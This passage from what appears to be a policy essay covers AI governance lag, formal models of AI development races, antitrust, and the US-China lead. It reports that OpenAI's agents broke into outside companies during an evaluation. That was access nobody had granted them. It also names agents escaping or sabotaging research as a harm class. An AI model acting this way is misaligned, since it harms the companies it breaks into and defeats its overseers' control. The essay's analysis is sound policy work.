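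Slow adoption can make misuse more harmful, because attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders have to wait for their organisations to install protections. If criminals can download a capable model six months after its first release, and a hospital needs two years from that release to install defences against it, the hospital is exposed for 18 months. Keeping the model from criminals for another three months would cut the exposure to 15 months, while halving the hospital's delay would cut it to six. On these invented numbers, resilience should come first, though three months may matter a great deal to a hospital that has almost finished installing its defences.

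They are wary of what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of government. They wrote while the June 2026 executive order was still a rumour. The Commerce Department's withdrawal of Anthropic's models that month seems to meet the first two tests and comes close to the third, because officials acted alone but used a power Congress had granted.

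### Companies that adopt their own inventions

AI companies can adopt a new model faster than anyone else, because they can use it as soon as training ends and need nobody's permission to change how they work. In February 2026, Dean Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the leading American laboratories had begun automating large parts of their research. He expected each to have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers within a year or two.

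Kapoor and Narayanan answer this case in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which describes an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days and a $3,000 budget for calls to AI models, according to R&D World. The papers' original authors then judged the results and rejected both.

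The logs showed why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course.

Two papers are a very small sample. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewers knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, the finding agrees with METR's experience that models do badly on tasks that require judgement. But a company can speed up its research without an AI that can do everything. Making half of all research a hundred times as fast would only double the overall pace, but doing the same for 95 per cent would make it almost 17 times as fast. Kapoor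 and Narayanan expect the remaining bottlenecks to be large, though they say that nobody yet knows.

Some dangers can arise before a system is adopted, so slow adoption would not give institutions more time to address them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted them. If the evaluation counts as a deployment, the claim that risks arise at deployment still holds, but deployment then begins inside the laboratory and the extra time disappears. According to the 2025 essay, systems would prove themselves in minor roles before anyone gave them access to anything important, but these agents took access that nobody had given them.

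### Which clock applies to which harm

For each harm, officials therefore need to ask what has to happen between a model gaining the relevant capability and someone being hurt.

| Harm | What sets the pace | Policy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses, biased hiring, faulty medical tools | Adoption by organisations | Rules on use, staged introduction, support for workers |
| Harm to users of chatbots and companions | Adoption by individuals, often fast | Duties on products, quick reporting of harm |
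| Fraud and cyberattacks | Capability for attackers, adoption for defenders | Early access for defenders, money for repairs |
| Biological attacks | Capability for information, access to materials for the rest | Screening of orders, control of materials |
| Agents escaping or sabotaging research inside a developer | Capability | Embedded evaluators, safety gates, waiting periods |

A policy can do harm if it is timed to AI research when it should be timed to adoption, or the reverse. A government that slowed frontier research to protect office jobs would give up benefits to prevent a change that its employment services might have had years to manage. A government that waited for adoption figures before inspecting AI developers would learn little from the figures, because a company's internal use of AI hardly shows up in a national survey.

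For most of these harms, Kapoor and colleagues recommend resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. The 2025 essay sorts the measures into four groups. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on three of them: protecting social foundations, such as a free press; building capacity, for instance by hiring technical experts into government; and setting up defences that help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience".

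But governance lag also affects resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government handles badly, while the executive can restrict a few companies with one decision. The hospital in the example above is slow because of ordinary budget and staffing limits, and a national strategy will not change that until someone funds the work. The main advantage of resilience is that work can start early, since most of these defences are useful before anyone knows which attack is coming.

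The fourth group, which is more contentious, includes releasing open models. This spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government cannot reverse the release of an open model as it could a subsidy, so officials have to judge the release by what the model can do on that day, even if hospitals and factories would be slow to adopt it.

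## Whether competition rules out slowing down

Addressing dangers that arise inside a developer requires limits on development itself. The usual objection is that whoever slows down alone loses the lead to a rival. If that is always true, developers will never wait for governance, which is the last premise of the argument that governance cannot keep pace.

### A dilemma or a lack of trust

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two rival countries that can each pause or advance. The table gives one country's payoff in invented units, which combine survival, strategic control and the cost of development.

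| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country gains by advancing whether its rival advances or pauses. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although both would have preferred the 2.5 from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises cannot solve it because each side gains by breaking its promise.

Suppose instead that advancing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2.0. Each country then wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is to pause or to advance. This is a coordination problem, which good information and some trust may solve.

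Some executives describe their position in the second way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men. Their statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

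### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

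A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and is then more likely to cause a disaster. No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

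s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because a team's skill then matters more than the corners it cuts.

The other two cases let teams know their own capability, or everyone's. The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2.

| Probability of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
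|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Teams know their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Teams know everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this race, the danger grows when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that sees a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A larger field is then more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful and still win.

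The result about knowledge does not hold in every case. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that openness makes rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may lead to a race to the bottom if they learn they are close. Teams in the 2013 model also choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot reward a competitor for slowing down.

### What changes when rivals can respond

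*Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models two firms that can observe each other. Each advances at the same speed until it decides to stop permanently. Developing the technology carries a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe.

A firm continues as long as further development raises its profits faster than it adds risk. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3 per cent but carry a 2 per cent chance of disaster, it continues. Once the monthly risk passes 3 per cent, it would rather stop, even if its rival had stopped and it could pull ahead. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither continues past that point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will notice and stop too.

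If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Distrust has a similar effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm suspects that the other is a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race forever, and faster monitoring can make an early stop harder to sustain because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

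In September they published a second model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above it. The firms earn more by keeping to the threshold than by racing when the hazard from racing exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β).

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they advance together at top speed. If profits grow by 20 per cent a year at top speed and safety advances at half that speed, the cut-off is 10 per cent a year.

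Firms may race even when they would all profit from joint restraint. In the model, racing is the only equilibrium at low hazard rates, both racing and pacing are possible at intermediate rates, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high rates. The firms care only about their own profits, so they tolerate much more danger than the public would. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely. Secrecy about internal models makes it less likely, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This effect of secrecy is a good argument for embedded evaluators. It reverses the lesson of 2013 because firms in this model can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

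People in a laboratory game behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's moves and fear of falling behind. A game with small stakes is weak evidence of how the head of an AI company would behave, but the results suggest that even cautious people can end up racing unsafely.

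### How much speed rivalry adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of rivalry among three laboratories in the same scenario as the risk-ceiling model. If the laboratories race, they take the same 18 months, with the same 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each may devote to capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability to 6 per cent.

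A laboratory accepts a month's delay only if that month reduces cumulative risk by enough. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 per cent is enough, which is the monthly rate at which the laboratories discount the future. A laboratory racing *N* − 1 others requires

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

With three laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which has the same effect as tripling the discount rate *r*. The rest of the effect comes from the prize for commercial leadership. The winner gets half the industry's final value (π = 0.5), and κ is set so that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

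Gan chose κ to reproduce an 18-month race, so the model is not evidence that rivalry explains the speed of real companies. The common rule also almost halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 per cent of computing power, and does not account for what customers lose by waiting. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent, so the direction of the result is the same under a milder assumption.

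The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one laboratory adopts the common rule alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. Restraint by one company therefore reduces the risk, contrary to the usual objection, but much less than a law would.

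Without a limit on speed, more safety research also reduces the risk less than one might hope. If every laboratory raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the racers respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. The White House Accord has the same weakness because it sets no limit on speed.

In the model, having fewer competitors slows the race and lowers the risk. Two laboratories take 28 months with a 53 per cent risk, while four take under 15 months with an 81 per cent risk. Mergers would, however, concentrate power, which is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint. Publishing every capability finding immediately would end the race in the model, because no laboratory could get ahead. But foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would read the findings too.

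### Antitrust law and the charge of capture

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call to pace AI development. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

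Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so plaintiffs would have to show that the companies coordinated. A private deal to slow research would be much more vulnerable to an antitrust suit. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standards work under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. He recommends keeping rules on research pace separate from any agreement on prices or output. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

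Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to AI companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but a minor one to a law that limits every developer. Under such a law, each company obeys the government and needs no deal with its rivals. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law.

Critics also object that compulsory pacing could benefit established firms. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh cite others, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that intervention could mainly protect these firms and their profits.

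Gan's model partly supports the critics. Its common rule is defined to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, so companies can have a financial motive to ask for a slowdown. But in the model they gain by avoiding a catastrophe, which the public also wants to avoid. The model has no prices, so it cannot be used to test whether customers would pay more.

Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. A cap that applies only to the most advanced models holds back the leaders and lets smaller firms catch up. A licence that every developer must buy, with tests only the largest companies can afford, would protect incumbents, as Sacks fears. An equal cap on all frontier companies falls in between, because it freezes their ranking.

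David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, asks who should set the pace. Company executives know the most about their models, but in Gan's example each company takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. Governments can take all of it into account, although the secrecy around the June 2026 withdrawal shows that the public may learn little about their reasons. A legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and let a regulator adjust the speed, which would at least make elected representatives accountable for that decision.

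### The American lead over China

Even a fair domestic law would not bind China. Estimates of the American lead vary with what they measure. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) finds a wider gap in cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project assumes an American lead of four to eight months. The gap between unreleased models remains uncertain.

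If the leader stopped, its rival would usually need longer than the lead to catch up, because part of its progress comes from copying and there would be less and less left to copy. Let *u* be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own research when the leader halts. In the simplest version of Gan's agreement model,

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

Catching up takes exactly as long as the lead if the follower copies nothing, and about twice as long if four-fifths of its progress is copied (*u* = 4).

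Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that these months matter less than chips, and puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. The think tank RAND estimated a smaller advantage in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), with 77 per cent of capacity in the United States and 12 per cent in China, or about six to one.

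A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and still match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. The United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if Chinese models were just as good. Parrack adds that a steadier pace may lose little time, since forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

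One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies stay divided. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. If the United States had nine times China's computing power and the largest American developer owned a quarter of the country's chips, that developer would still have 2.25 times as much computing power as all of China. If it owned only a ninth, it would have no advantage. The objection therefore has force if American computing power is spread widely.

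Export controls might also fail during a slowdown. If the leading American laboratories' advantage in computing power over their Chinese counterparts fell from 3.5 times to 1.5 times, their advantage in research speed would shrink from about 1.9 times to 1.2 times, assuming speed grows with the square root of computing power. Anthropic wants tighter controls for this reason, and thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its lead in chips.

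The last objection is that the United States might fall behind by accident. With research 1.9 times as fast as China's, it could make up a six-month deficit in about seven months. That is reassuring if a temporary Chinese lead is harmless, but much less so if China could use those months to start an intelligence explosion or gain a decisive military advantage.

### China's response and the incident channel

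Chinese officials have responded to the American debate by holding talks, but have not accepted a limit on the speed of AI development. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit on 25 September, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" but do not mention a pause, cap or inspection.

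Xi Jinping said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes it harder to claim that China would never consider restraint, though it doesn't commit the government to anything.

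The channel resembles the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could shorten the first stage of governance lag for accidents, such as an agent that escapes and attacks foreign computers. It would not reveal a secret training run, because a cheating country would be unlikely to report itself.

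### What an agreement would have to verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three things inspectors might check: where the computing power is, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a model's test results are genuine. The AI Futures Project's proposed treaty relies on similar checks. Each country would declare its chips, inspectors would count them, and large training runs could take place only in audited data centres. The treaty would pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

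Gan's agreement model shows why a pause that long is hard to sustain. Companies keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later can move faster. With computing power doubling every six months, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheats from the first day, 8.6 months if it begins cheating after a year, and 5.7 if it begins after two. After two years, the capability gap is the same, but there is only about half as much time to detect cheating and respond.

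In the first table, cheating has a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other country detects it in time and resumes development. Honest cooperation has a payoff of 2.5. A country is therefore indifferent between cheating and cooperating when its chance of being caught in time is 0.7/2.2, about 32 per cent. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep that chance constant, and at some point the burden of inspections outweighs the agreement's benefits.

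In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out any agreement from the start. Verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

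These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. The example also assumes that even a temporary lead is decisive, although in the same scenario the original leader would still reach the final milestone first. The mechanism, in which growing computing power shortens the response time, is more robust than the dates. A treaty that also limited new chips would make the response time shrink more slowly, and one that froze them would stop it from shrinking. Customers would then lose the extra AI services those chips could have provided.

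### How much delay a leader could afford

Without an agreement, the United States has to judge whether it can slow down by how far ahead of China it is. The table uses the simple formula above to show how long the United States could halt completely before China would catch up.

| Estimate | Lead | Longest halt if China copies nothing | Longest halt if four-fifths of its progress is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
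| Raschka, general benchmarks | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | 4–8 months | 8–16 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 12–14 months |

Anthropic's 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks over six generations of models, which is safe under every estimate. Waits of 60 days could add a year. Taken as a single halt, a year would be safe only if the lead is at least six months and China depends heavily on copying. Spreading the delay out makes it safer because the leader keeps advancing.

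A partial slowdown can last much longer than a halt. If a Chinese laboratory puts half its computing power into capability research, an American one with 3.5 times as much total computing power needs only 14 per cent of its own to match it. The 15 per cent cap on capability research that Larsen and Dean favour would barely preserve the lead while the advantage in chips lasted. Under a 5 per cent cap, a six-month lead would last roughly 15 months, again by the square-root rule. If the follower is much weaker, as Gan assumes, even a 1 per cent cap would keep the United States ahead.

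Staying ahead does not make the world safe if the country behind keeps racing. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month American pause with continued safety research cuts the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. But a monthly ceiling on American risk raises that probability to 97 per cent, because the ceiling slows the leader late, when both countries' models are most dangerous, and gives the less careful follower time to catch up. The fall to 29 per cent depends on the assumption that all danger ends once the first country reaches the final milestone. If the follower's development stayed dangerous after that, an American pause would reduce the risk by much less.

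All these estimates of how long a delay could last also assume that China cannot steal the leading models, but Christiano worries that it could. If so, every estimate would fall to almost zero.
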